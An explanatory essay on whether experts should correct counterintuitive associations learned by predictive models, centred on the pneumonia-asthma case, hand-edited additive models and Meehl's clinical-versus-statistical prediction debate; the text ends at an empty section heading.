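# Should expert priors override counterintuitive associations a model has learned?

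## How a model comes to contradict its experts

A predictive model is a formula that a computer fits to records of past cases and then applies to new ones. Experts in the field have beliefs about the same cases before they see the model, called expert priors. A lung specialist, for example, expects worse disease to mean higher risk. Most of what a model learns agrees with the experts, but sometimes it learns a counterintuitive association, a relation whose direction or shape contradicts what they expect. For example, a chronic illness may seem to protect people from dying. Anyone who wants to use the model then has to decide whether to override that association.

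Researchers face the same decision when they change facts or concepts inside large language models. The standard example, though, concerns a rule about asthma in a 1990s hospital project.

### The pneumonia project

The Cost-Effective Health-Care project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center aimed to identify people with pneumonia who could safely recover at home, in large part to save money. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used estimated costs of $7,517 for a hospital case in 1994 and at most $421 for a case treated outside. Keeping low-risk patients out of hospital could also be good for them, because hospitals are risky for people with weak immune systems. Doctors worked with machine-learning researchers from Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University to train many kinds of model to predict which patients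 would die. The hospital would then admit patients with a high predicted risk and send those with a low risk home with antibiotics.

One of these models was a list of rules, described in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995). One program searched the records for if-then rules, such as that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 is at low risk. Another chose the subset of rules with the lowest total penalty for mistakes on the training records. The researchers could penalize a death among the "low risk" patients up to 80 times as heavily as a survivor among the "high risk" ones. The rules were less accurate than the neural networks the team also trained, but anyone could read them. The system produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia.

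The story comes from Rich Caruana, who worked on the project's neural networks as a graduate student; Ambrosino and colleagues do not report the rule. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the team asked the doctors about the rule, and they said it was probably a true pattern. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk in pneumonia, so they had probably admitted most of these patients at once, possibly straight to intensive care. People with asthma also pay attention to their breathing and probably seek help sooner. Early arrival and aggressive treatment together could have pushed their death rate below everybody else's. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) states as fact that asthmatics were admitted directly to intensive care. Neither account reports how many were, so the explanation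 rests on what the doctors thought likely.

The rule was dangerous because a hospital that used the predictions as the project intended would send asthmatics home. They would then lose the care that, according to the doctors, had kept such patients alive.

The neural networks had presumably picked up the same pattern. The team thought it could fix the asthma problem by retraining without any asthmatics, dropping the asthma variable, or relabeling the asthmatics in the training data as deaths. But a cruder model had exposed this error by luck, and the team worried that the networks might contain others nobody had seen. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team therefore chose logistic regression, a standard statistical method that gives each variable one fixed weight. It had also learned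 the asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight that a person could change from negative to zero or positive.

That choice gave up some accuracy in exchange for a readable model. The usual measure is the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Caruana and colleagues report a wide gap on one dataset, where the neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression only 0.77.

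The team probably gave up less accuracy by choosing a readable model than the famous pair of numbers suggests. The two numbers match results that Cooper and colleagues published in 2005 for 2,287 patients, 686 of whom they held back for testing. Their models predicted "dire outcomes", which included deaths, severe complications and some intensive-care admissions. Logistic regression scored 0.828 when they trained it on 1,200 cases but 0.774 when they trained it on all 1,601, and they suggest that their way of choosing variables may have caused the drop. On the project's other dataset, with 14,199 patients and death as the outcome, the network's lead was about 0.02. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on that larger dataset by the share of deaths among the patients each model predicted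 would survive. All eight came within one percentage point of each other.

### Reading a model one curve at a time

Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 patients with a kind of model that is both accurate and readable. A generalized additive model (GAM) sums one separate curve per feature:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, x₁ to xₙ are the patient's features (age, temperature, whether they have asthma), and each f is a curve the computer fits to the data. The left side is the log-odds, a scale on which separate contributions can be added. β₀ is a baseline that applies to everyone. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

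Caruana and colleagues used a version called GA2M, which adds a few terms that each depend on two features and can be viewed as heat maps. Age and cancer need such a term because risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest in the youngest.

Each curve shows how much a given value adds to the score. The overall death rate in these data was 10.86%, or about −2.1 in log-odds. The age curve adds 0.35 at age 86, which by itself raises the predicted risk to about 15%. Suppose the asthma curve subtracts 0.3 for people who have asthma (a figure made up for this example). An 86-year-old with asthma then has a predicted risk of about 11%. Deleting the asthma curve returns the prediction to 15%, and redrawing it so that asthma adds 0.3 raises the prediction to about 19%. Caruana and colleagues shift every curve so that its average over the training patients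 is zero, which means that deleting one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall.

The dataset had 46 features, and 1,542 of the patients had died. The GA2M used ten pairwise terms and reached an AUC of 0.857. The plain GAM reached 0.854, random forests (a much less readable method that combines many decision trees) reached 0.846, and logistic regression reached 0.843. These differences are small, but they show that using a readable model did not reduce performance here.

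The asthma pattern came back. Two more turned up that the 1990s team had not noticed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected early and aggressive care again, and said that they would remove or edit both terms if further investigation bore this out. I̶t̶ 

is possible, though, that chest pain has a different explanation. The 1997 comparison by Cooper and colleagues used the same patients and variables, and lists this one as pleuritic chest pain, a sharp pain on breathing that pneumonia itself can cause. A patient with that symptom need not have had any doctor watching over them beforehand.

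AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. The other common measure is calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives a group of patients a 10% risk of death, about one in ten of them dies. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving every probability predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave its ranking and AUC unchanged, but the model would then underestimate risk by half.

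Researchers usually compute both measures on held-back patients from the same hospitals, who received the same kind of care, so the asthma pattern should hold among them too. A model that keeps the pattern will therefore tend to score better, and an edit that makes the model safer for admission decisions can make its scores worse. High accuracy on test data isn't enough to decide whether the asthma curve should stay.

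### Where the odd curves come from

At least five things can produce a counterintuitive association: chance, the way people recorded the data, the treatment patients received, the way patients got into the dataset, and a real relation the experts missed. The pneumonia data contain a possible example of each.

Chance is the dullest. The model gave patients over 100 a lower risk than patients in their nineties, or as Caruana (2017), in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, put it, "Age 105 is safer than Age 95". Very few of the patients were older than 95. Caruana and colleagues had fitted the model to 100 random resamples of the data, and the curve varied enough at that end to be consistent with a flat risk. They suspected mild overfitting, meaning that the model had fitted noise. (They did leave open that people who reach such an age are unusually robust.)

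Recording artefacts can look even stranger. The database gave a heart rate of zero for 91% of the patients because it stored both normal and missing values as zero. A zero meant only that nobody had recorded an abnormal value. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, so the model's curve over that range was not based on any data. Breathing rate had the same problem, and the model predicted low risk for patients with zero breaths per minute.

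A model can also contradict its experts because of confounding by care, in which sicker patients are treated more, so their recorded outcomes include the benefit of treatment. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) uses the asthma case as its "canonical example". *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) warns more generally that a patient may appear to be at low risk because similar patients received adequate treatment, and that it is then dangerous to conclude that the patient needs less treatment.

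In the 2005 study by Cooper and colleagues, the neural network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients at the threshold examined, and only five of those 394 had a dire outcome. But doctors had treated 132 of the 394 in hospital, and the researchers acknowledged that they had to assume these people would have done just as well at home. A trial that sent patients home or to hospital at random would test the assumption. Cooper and colleagues rejected such a trial as unethical in their 1997 study, because it would probably send some severely ill people home.

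Sometimes the records contain no untreated patients for comparison. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gave the example of a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. If the staff always follow that policy, no model trained on their records can learn what happens to such patients without aspirin.

Selection into the data is easy to confuse with confounding by care, but it can make asthmatics appear to be at lower risk even if treatment doesn't help them. All 14,199 patients were in hospital, a limitation that Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledged. If doctors admit asthmatics with mild pneumonia as a precaution but send home equally ill patients without asthma, the asthmatics in the database will be less ill on average than the other inpatients and will die at a lower rate. The inpatient data also limit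 the doctors' explanation, because admission alone can't distinguish the asthmatics when everyone in the database was admitted. The asthmatics must have arrived earlier, received more intensive care in hospital, or differed in some other way.

Finally, the experts may have missed something real, and asthma itself could be an example. In *Asthma is associated with a lower risk of sepsis and sepsis-related mortality*, Zein and colleagues (2017) studied patients in US hospitals with pneumonia and other infections. Patients with asthma were less likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and less likely to die of it. The researchers hypothesized that the inflammatory pathways active in asthma may help the body contain an infection. They point out that in mice lacking the receptor for one inflammatory signal, infection spreads further and kills more often.

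*Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* is a cohort study of people who were all critically ill with severe sepsis. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, against 34.4% of those without asthma. Admission to intensive care can hardly explain the difference, because all the patients were that ill, although earlier arrival or different drugs still could. The asthma group was also small, with 27 deaths among 125 patients.

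Studies of COVID-19 disagree about whether patients with asthma are less likely to die. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of Spanish studies, found that their odds of death were 22% lower. New York Medical College's *Asthma Found to Have Profound Impact on COVID-19 Patients in New Study* (2024) describes an analysis of 339,873 adults in US hospitals in which patients with asthma were five times as likely to die. COVID-19 is a different disease from the pneumonia of the 1980s, and none of these studies shows what happens to an asthmatic with pneumonia who stays at home. Still, people usually repeat the intensive-care explanation with more confidence than the evidence supports. Care, selection and biology could each explain part of the pattern. A reader can't separate them by looking at the curve, but statistical tests for treatment effects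 can help where the records include treatments.

### Two ways to overrule a model

Experts can overrule a model by editing it after training or constraining it during training. An edit is a manual change to the trained model, such as deleting the asthma curve or flipping the sign of a weight. Researchers later built GAM Changer, an interface for making such edits. A constraint limits which functions the model may learn. A common one is monotonicity, which requires that the prediction never decrease (or never increase) as a given feature rises with the others held fixed. If the team had required risk never to fall with age, the dip above 100 could not have appeared.

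Editing one curve leaves all the others as they were, even though the computer fitted them alongside the original version of that curve. Under a constraint, the computer fits everything else around the rule, so the other terms can shift to make up for what the rule forbids. When Caruana smoothed the age curve without a matching constraint on the pairwise terms, the detail moved into those terms.

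Dropping a feature and retraining carries a similar risk, because the effect can return through a correlated feature. Wheezing might stand in for asthma, for example. Caruana advises keeping asthma in the model, where people can see its effect and edit it.

Experts may also learn less from imposing a constraint than from editing a model. They make an edit in response to something they have seen, whereas they write a constraint in advance from what they expect, and if the data disagree, they may never find out.

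People disagree about when either method is wise. Some hold that experts should correct the model, because a misleading curve can kill patients and the experts know things that aren't in the records. Others would leave the model alone, because it accurately describes what happened to patients under the care they got (which is what an insurer needs to know) and because experts are sometimes wrong. Still others object that the model estimates the wrong risk, since a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk of death if the patient goes home, and nobody can find that by redrawing a curve.

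## The case for correcting the model

People who want experts to correct a model can accept that it describes the records accurately. They object to acting on its predictions, because associations like the asthma one may no longer hold once a hospital relies on them.

Whether that matters depends on who uses the model. Caruana's *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* calls the unedited pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how many of its asthmatic customers will die under the care they usually get. It doesn't choose that care, so its predictions don't change the death rate. Deleting the asthma term would make the insurer overestimate deaths among asthmatics.

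Better data might settle what happens to asthmatics at home, but hospitals often can't ethically collect them, which is why Cooper and colleagues ruled out a randomized trial. Records from more hospitals would show the same pattern if doctors there treat asthmatics the same way. Doctors know things about asthma that didn't come from these records, and people who favour correction see no reason to set that knowledge aside for lack of a trial. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes doctors who wanted strong evidence before accepting a surprising curve that showed lower risk for people over 100. Without that evidence, they feared the model would deprive old patients of care they needed.

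The argument also rests on unequal costs. A patient whom the hospital admits needlessly loses a few days, while one whom it wrongly sends home may die. Let C_M be the cost of a missed case and C_F the cost of a false alarm. For a patient with probability p of the bad outcome, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_M and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_F. Acting is the better choice when

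p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The heaviest penalty in the 1990s rule-learning work treated a missed death as 80 times as bad as a needless admission. At that ratio, the hospital should admit anyone whose risk exceeds 1/81, or about 1.2%. A curve that is too high for some group then wastes some beds, but one that is too low can lead to deaths, so experts who don't know which error they face would rather have the curve too high. They might prefer the opposite in other diseases. Wang and colleagues say that false alarms are the greater danger in prostate cancer screening, so experts there might concentrate on lowering predicted risks.

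Editing the model requires arguing that its probabilities are wrong for a particular group. It isn't enough that one kind of error does more harm than the other, because the decision threshold already accounts for that if the probabilities are right. A hospital could protect asthmatics by lowering the threshold for everyone, but it would then admit many other patients whose low risk nobody doubts.

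### Why the suspect feature should stay in

In his slides, Caruana extends the advice about asthma to any feature that might cause trouble. He recommends keeping the feature in, letting the model become as biased as it can, and deleting or editing the terms after seeing what it has learned. If the feature is left out, its effect can return through features correlated with it.

Suppose that wheezing is a proxy for asthma, and that in a model with both features asthma subtracts 0.3 from a patient's score and wheezing adds 0.1. Suppose also that 70% of patients who wheeze have asthma, against 10% of those who don't. (All these numbers are made up.) Without the asthma column, the model can't separate wheezing patients with asthma from the others, so the effect it gives to wheezing is a blend:

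0.1 − 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.1) = −0.08

Leaving asthma out of training makes wheezing seem protective, because wheezing's coefficient absorbs part of asthma's effect. The new coefficient is the sum of wheezing's own effect and the part it absorbs, exactly in ordinary linear regression and approximately on the log-odds scale. Asthmatics who wheeze still look safer than other patients, and so do wheezing patients who never had asthma and may never have received the extra care asthmatics get. If asthma stays in the model during training, wheezing keeps its coefficient of 0.1, and an editor can then delete the asthma term without the association reappearing elsewhere. This works less well when two features nearly always occur together, because training may split the effect between them.

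Editing a model's curves doesn't work for a variable nobody recorded. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) predicted deaths in intensive care from 17 features. None of these said whether a patient was intubated (on a breathing tube), so there was no intubation curve to edit. When the researchers later recovered that information, they could predict it from the other features with 97% accuracy. Their model had been using a measure of blood oxygen as a proxy for intubation. Among patients whose oxygen measure was high, which is normally a good sign, 13% of those intubated died, compared with 4.6% of the others.

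### Editing a sepsis model by hand

Wang and colleagues, a team that includes Caruana, built GAM Changer so that doctors could edit a model without writing code. It runs in a web browser and draws each curve of a GAM. The user selects part of a curve and can drag it, straighten it, level it with the part next to it, set it to zero or make it monotone. For the monotone edit, the program finds the closest curve that never changes direction, giving more weight to stretches with many patients. After each edit it recalculates the accuracy, either for all patients or only for those affected, and shows how the affected patients differ from the rest. It also keeps a log where users can record their reasons.

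A doctor on the team tried editing a model of sepsis in children, discussing each edit with three researchers by video before making it. The data covered 26,564 patients at a large hospital. Seven features were measurements such as temperature, and 83 marked whether a word such as "fever" or "fall" appeared in the note on why the child had come in. The model had an AUC of 0.865.

The temperature curve was U-shaped, as the doctor expected, because both fever and an abnormally low temperature are signs of severe sepsis. But it also had a peak near 96°F. Nothing in physiology makes 96°F more dangerous than 95°F, so the doctor replaced the peak with a straight line. Between 100 and 104°F the curve was roughly flat, possibly because of fever-reducing drugs, except for a dip just above 103°F. The team suspected that doctors wait to see how children with these temperatures respond to the drugs,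 so any sepsis treatment comes too late for the model to count. The doctor levelled the dip because it might make these children look healthier than they were. Several smaller dips between 104 and 105.5°F had no explanation, and the doctor made that stretch monotone. "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer," the doctor said, and described the catastrophe of a child dying because one of those dips kept the model from raising the alarm.

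The doctor made smaller changes to the breathing-rate curve, which showed predicted risk by how far a child's breaths per minute were from the normal rate for their age. Predicted risk fell once the rate was more than 21 below normal, which made no physiological sense, so the doctor flattened that end. Above normal, predicted risk sometimes fell as the rate increased, although it should not have. The doctor corrected this with the monotone tool, which kept a plateau between 8 and 28 extra breaths that a straight line would have erased. Many children in that range have bronchiolitis or asthma and probably don't need treatment for sepsis.

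The doctor edited the model's blood pressure scores for safety as well as accuracy. Predicted risk peaked at 15 points below normal and fell for lower readings, so the doctor raised the score for all lower readings to a fixed 0.38. Only 19 of the 5,000 children loaded into the tool had readings more than 20 points below normal, and most such readings are probably measurement errors, which the doctor preferred the model to treat as high risk. Predicted risk also jumped for readings more than 95 points above normal, again probably because of errors, but the doctor left that jump alone because it could only cause false alarms.

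These edits are hard to judge because the doctor had trained the model to predict whether a child received treatment for sepsis, although Wang and colleagues also describe its score as the risk of dying from sepsis. A dip in the curve may mean only that doctors treat such children less often. Removing the dip makes the model worse at predicting what doctors do. It may make the model a better guide to how they should treat children, but there is no way to check this from the records. The team planned to adapt the edited model for use in a large hospital and monitor it there, but the paper has no results on whether any children did better.

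### Two patients in five thousand

The team also edited the pneumonia model. *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), which describes the prototype, gives the asthma term as −0.2. Setting it to zero raises the predicted risk of an otherwise average patient with asthma from about 9% to about 11%. The team smoothed a sudden rise in predicted risk between the ages of 86 and 87, which they feared could keep people in their early eighties from getting the care they needed. They also raised the predicted risk of patients over 100 to that of slightly younger people.

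The edit above age 100 lowered accuracy by 0.0004 on 5,000 patients from the training data. It affected 28 of them, mostly women, and the whole drop came from two survivors among the 28 whom the model now misclassified. Accuracy among the 28 fell by 7 percentage points. Even if the edit had made the model wrong about all 28, overall accuracy would have dropped by little more than half a percentage point. The overall figure therefore doesn't show that a local edit is harmless, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such figures respond weakly to small edits. They regard accuracy as secondary and want to judge an edited model by how it performs in its intended use.

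### Seven data scientists and a loan curve

Wang and colleagues watched seven data scientists, four from finance, two from healthcare and one from media, use GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay their loans. All seven had met counterintuitive patterns in their own work, and one said that making curves monotone and removing small bumps had improved accuracy after deployment. All seven also gave GAM Changer the top score for being enjoyable to use, but the team had recruited them from a GAM library's message board, so they probably liked this kind of model already. Experts may also disagree about whether a curve needs correcting.

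One suggested task was to raise the score of applicants with very little debt relative to their income. In the model, the predicted chance of repayment rose as the debt-to-income ratio went from 0% to 3%, stayed level until 8%, and then fell. Five participants thought the low score near 0% made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of them raised it anyway. One wanted a monotone curve and expected other features, such as the number of open accounts, to account for inexperience, and the other did not want to punish people for having no debt. A third participant was uncomfortable with the change and would have asked finance experts first, and a fourth kept the trend but smoothed out bumps that looked like overfitting.

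The argument that relies on other features is weaker than it seems. The low score at the start of the debt curve is roughly what remained after the model accounted for the number of open accounts, and the other curves won't compensate for what the editor removes.

The participant who made that argument also worried that people would use the tool irresponsibly: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." Another thought it more objective to retrain the model until it learned the expected patterns. But retraining also depends on someone's judgment about which patterns to expect and when to stop, and with a log of manual edits, others can at least see what was changed. Wang and colleagues concede that their safeguards can't stop a user from overfitting the model, adding a harmful bias or manipulating its predictions on purpose.

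### Explanations and acceptance

Some people edit models for reasons other than accuracy. Two participants had to remove counterintuitive patterns at work because of the Adverse Action Notice Requirement, which obliges lenders to explain their decisions to loan applicants. Applicants call and ask for the reasons on the spot, and it would be awkward to tell one of them that having less debt had counted against them. A lender therefore has grounds to edit the curve even if the pattern is real. The explanation staff give is then honest, because it describes how the edited model decides, but the edit makes decisions easier to explain by changing who gets a loan.

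Experts may also refuse to use a model that contradicts what they know, even if it is accurate. In *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) had a program learn rules for detecting early dementia from two tests of memory and orientation. One rule classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street. The researchers then added a constraint that stopped the program from treating a wrong answer as a sign of health or a right answer as a sign of illness. Accuracy was 90.6% without the constraint and 90.7% with it.

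The researchers asked two neurologists to rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they would be to follow each set of rules. The first, who had worked on the project for about a year, gave the unconstrained rules an average of 3.25 and the constrained ones 5.56. The second, who had no connection with the project, gave them 0.25 and 2.38. The constraint raised both neurologists' ratings, but the second was still mostly unwilling to follow the rules. In a further comparison, on dementia and the risk of intellectual disability, the same three researchers found that the constrained rules were at least as accurate and that experts were, on average, more willing to use them. They published it in 2001 as *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*.

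When two models are equally accurate, it is reasonable to pick the one that doctors will use. But their willingness to use it is poor evidence that it is right, because a model that repeats an expert's mistake will also seem sensible to that expert. Doctors can also be wary of explanations that look too simple. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians*, physicians unanimously rejected a display that summed up a complex system in a few rules, and one called it "False security." The curves of a GAM avoid this problem because they are the whole model, not a summary of it, but a smooth curve doesn't show which parts came from patient data and which parts an editor drew.

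### Choosing the size of a correction

An expert may know that a curve points the wrong way without knowing what it should look like. Wang and colleagues call it conservative to set the asthma term to zero, but they admit that asthmatics may be at higher risk than average. Setting the term to zero changes the model very little, and a much larger change might be safer for patients. If asthmatics would die at home twice as often as other patients, the edited model would still underestimate their risk by half, and the error wouldn't show up in the hospital's records.

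Larger corrections require more such choices. Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026), in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, edited an additive model of where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The model lowered the predicted risk where groundwater lay less than 0.7 metres deep, although waterlogged soil should slide more easily. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and two of those had slid. The researchers chose by hand which points of the groundwater curve to trust and fitted an S-shaped curve to them. They did the same for the strength of shaking, drew the curve for distance to the river as a step, and replaced parts of three pairwise terms that differed too much from the new curves.

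Editing the model lowered its accuracy on held-out sites from 0.80 to 0.75 and its AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edited model missed four fewer sites than the original but raised 57 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if missing a site is more than 14 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering the original model's threshold might have caught four more sites with fewer added false alarms, since its AUC was higher.

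The lost accuracy is harder to justify here than in the asthma case, where doctors' treatment could explain why a misleading curve predicts well. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that their model used other features to compensate for a missing one, such as soil type. If so, their edits removed that compensation without adding the missing information. The edited model might still do better in another earthquake, where shallow groundwater may occur in different soils, but they tested it only on Christchurch.

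Gennatas and colleagues did test on different data, and they found that correction helped. They turned their intensive-care model into 126 short rules, each describing a group of patients, and asked 15 clinicians to judge each group's risk without seeing its death rate. By examining the largest disagreements between the clinicians and the model, the researchers found the missing information about breathing tubes. They also found a coding error. The database gave intubated patients the lowest possible score on a coma scale because nobody could test their responses. The researchers then rebuilt the model without the rules that the clinicians disputed most. Its AUC fell on held-back patients from the original data but rose on a recoded version of the same records and on patients the hospital treated in the following years.

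This is better evidence for expert correction than any single edited curve, although it comes from one hospital. It also shows that correction can go too far, since performance fell again when the researchers kept only the 53 rules on which clinicians and data agreed most closely. The clinicians also overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise in fair condition, and underestimated the danger of high urea and bilirubin in the blood.

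### Letting a language model look for the faults

A GAM with dozens of features gives experts many curves to inspect, and language models can do some of that work. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models* (2023), Lengerich and colleagues had a language model check a GAM one curve at a time, flag curves that seemed to contradict medical knowledge and suggest repairs. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) derives confidence intervals for each curve, which an editor could use to see whether a dip is larger than chance would produce. These intervals can't expose confounding by care, because data from more patients given the same treatment only narrows the intervals around the misleading pattern.

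Automatic repair aimed at accuracy would also miss the asthma problem, because the asthma term predicts well on hospital records. In *NSR-Boost* (2026), for example, a language model writes small functions that patch an existing model where it predicts badly.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, tested how well GPT-6 Astra, a current language model, finds faults in models when it can see only their predictions. They trained eight models of several kinds, including GAMs, on patients from a large stroke trial, and planted a flaw in each of 24 copies, such as a risk factor with its effect reversed. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. But 60% of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check failed the check, mostly because the reported step was real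 but too small to count. GPT-6 Astra also reported problems in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw, so someone who acted on every report would redraw many harmless curves.

Another of their results supports distrusting surprising associations. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the unaltered models that went beyond the established risk factors. Only 68, or 11%, held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of features. All 17 established relationships that the researchers tested held. Some of the 533 failures may be real effects too weak for the later data to confirm. An expert who deleted all 601 would have removed a lot of noise, but also the 68 relationships that held.

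## The case for keeping what the model learned

People who would leave the model alone start from the insurer's position that an association produced entirely by treatment still predicts deaths correctly as long as the treatment stays the same. They also point out that experts have a poor record at prediction compared with formulas, and that trials have overturned beliefs doctors held confidently.

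### Forecasting deaths among admitted patients

Suppose a hospital wants to forecast deaths among pneumonia patients it has already admitted, to plan staffing and compare its results with those of other hospitals. Nobody will use the forecast to decide who gets a bed or how to treat them. Consider 1,000 of these patients who have asthma and are average in every other way. With the asthma term of −0.2 that Wang and colleagues reported, the model predicts a risk of about 9.1% for each patient, or 91 deaths in total. If an editor sets the term to zero, the forecast rises to 109. If the original model was well calibrated for asthmatics and their care hasn't changed, about 91 will die, so the edit has introduced an error of 18 deaths. Flipping the term to +0.2 would raise the forecast to about 130.

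The edit spoils the forecast for asthmatics in particular, but an average score hardly registers it. If a patient's true risk is p and the model predicts q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the error due to chance, which no model can remove. Moving the prediction q away from the true risk p, in either direction, adds (q − p)² to the expected squared error. In this example, even among asthmatics alone, chance contributes 0.0825 and the edit adds only 0.0003.

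The error does more damage if the hospital uses the forecast to judge its own care, for example by dividing actual deaths by predicted deaths. With 91 deaths against a forecast of 109, the ratio is 0.83, so a hospital whose treatment of asthmatics is ordinary appears to save one in six of those who would die elsewhere. If asthmatics then had to wait longer for treatment and 109 of them died, the ratio would be 1, and the hospital would see no cause for concern, even though the model was edited to protect asthmatics. With the original model's forecast of 91, the hospital would have seen 18 more deaths than predicted.

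All this holds only while care stays the same, and the forecast itself can change care. If the score appears on the patient's chart, a nurse with too many patients may check less often on those with low scores, including asthmatics. The forecast is then part of a treatment decision, and the objection from the admissions case applies again. A new drug or a shortage of intensive-care beds could also make the old association outdated. A hospital that keeps the asthma term should therefore regularly compare predicted and actual deaths among asthmatics. It can do this from its own records because it treats the patients whose risk it forecasts.

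### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists have argued since the middle of the last century about whether an expert should overrule a statistical prediction. Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, set out the question in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. To predict whether a patient will recover, for example, a clinician can read the patient's file and form a judgment, or a formula can combine the facts using fixed weights. About 20 studies had compared the two methods, and in every one the formula did at least as well, although many of the formulas were far from the best possible. In one comparison with psychiatric staff, the formula's inputs were vague impressions of the kind the staff formed in their daily work. Its predictions were still much more accurate than the staff's, which suggests that the staff were better at noticing things about patients than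 at weighing what they noticed.

Later studies mostly had the same result. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a formula or some other mechanical rule. After converting the results to a common scale, they found that the formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and their advantage did not depend on how experienced the clinicians were. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface to Meehl's book, in which he put the share of studies where clinicians did better at no more than 5%.

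Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl gave several reasons why formulas can predict better than clinicians in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). A formula always gives the same answer for the same facts, while a clinician's judgment shifts with tiredness or the last case they saw. Fitting a formula to outcomes also gives little weight to facts that don't predict them. Clinicians often don't find out how their predictions turned out, so they can't correct their judgment in the same way.

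An expert who redraws a risk curve is setting a weight by hand, and people in these studies were bad at weighing factors. But the edited model is still a formula that applies the same weight to every patient with asthma, so the edit brings in the expert's mistakes about asthma but not their inconsistency from one patient to the next. Because the studies mostly tested people who judged one case at a time, they may make editing look worse than it is.

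Doctors making diagnoses also did better against prediction rules than the clinicians in Meehl's studies did. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) covers short checklists and scores that doctors use to decide whether a patient has a disease. The rules were rarely superior to the doctors' own judgment. No rule both missed a smaller share of diagnoses and ruled out the disease in more patients than the doctors did, and a gain on one measure usually came with a loss on the other. The review covers few studies, but it is a reason not to assume that a result from psychology holds in the emergency room.

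A more basic problem with using this evidence against the doctors in the pneumonia project is that the studies tested a different kind of judgment. They scored predictions against what happened to people. For example, a clinician and a formula would each predict who would relapse, and the records later showed which was right. The doctors who distrusted the asthma rule were worried about what would happen to patients who were sent home. Even if formulas had predicted better in all 136 comparisons, we still wouldn't know what would happen to those patients.

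### The broken-leg exception

Meehl thought people should sometimes override the formula. He imagined an equation that gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight. The equation has no term for broken legs because nobody in the data had one, so a sensible person who learns that the professor has just broken a leg will ignore the prediction. Meehl's example works because the leg is certainly broken and will almost certainly keep the professor at home.

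In practice, clinicians see far too many exceptions to the formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl looked at studies in which clinicians saw the formula's conclusion and could overrule it. The clinicians would have been more accurate if they had always accepted it, because their overrides introduced more errors than they corrected.

Overruling a formula's yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong more than half the time in the cases the clinician picks. Suppose a formula is right in 80% of 1,000 cases, and a clinician overrules it in 100 of them. Even if the clinician is good at spotting likely errors, and the formula is wrong in 40 of those 100 cases (twice its usual rate), reversing all 100 predictions corrects 40 and ruins 60. That makes 20 more errors than if the clinician had done nothing. Sensing that a case is unusual isn't enough reason to overrule the formula,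 because nearly every case is unusual in some way to someone who knows it well.

Asthma by itself is a weak reason to override the model, unlike the professor's broken leg. The pneumonia records included people with asthma, so the model could learn how they fared. A doctor who raises the predicted risk for an admitted asthmatic because "asthma is dangerous" is probably making the mistake that Dawes and colleagues described. Sending the asthmatic home is different, because the records cover only inpatients. The model has no data on patients recovering at home, just as the equation did not account for the professor's broken leg. The change in care is the new fact, but its effect is less certain than that of a broken leg on a trip to the cinema.

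### Beliefs that failed in trials

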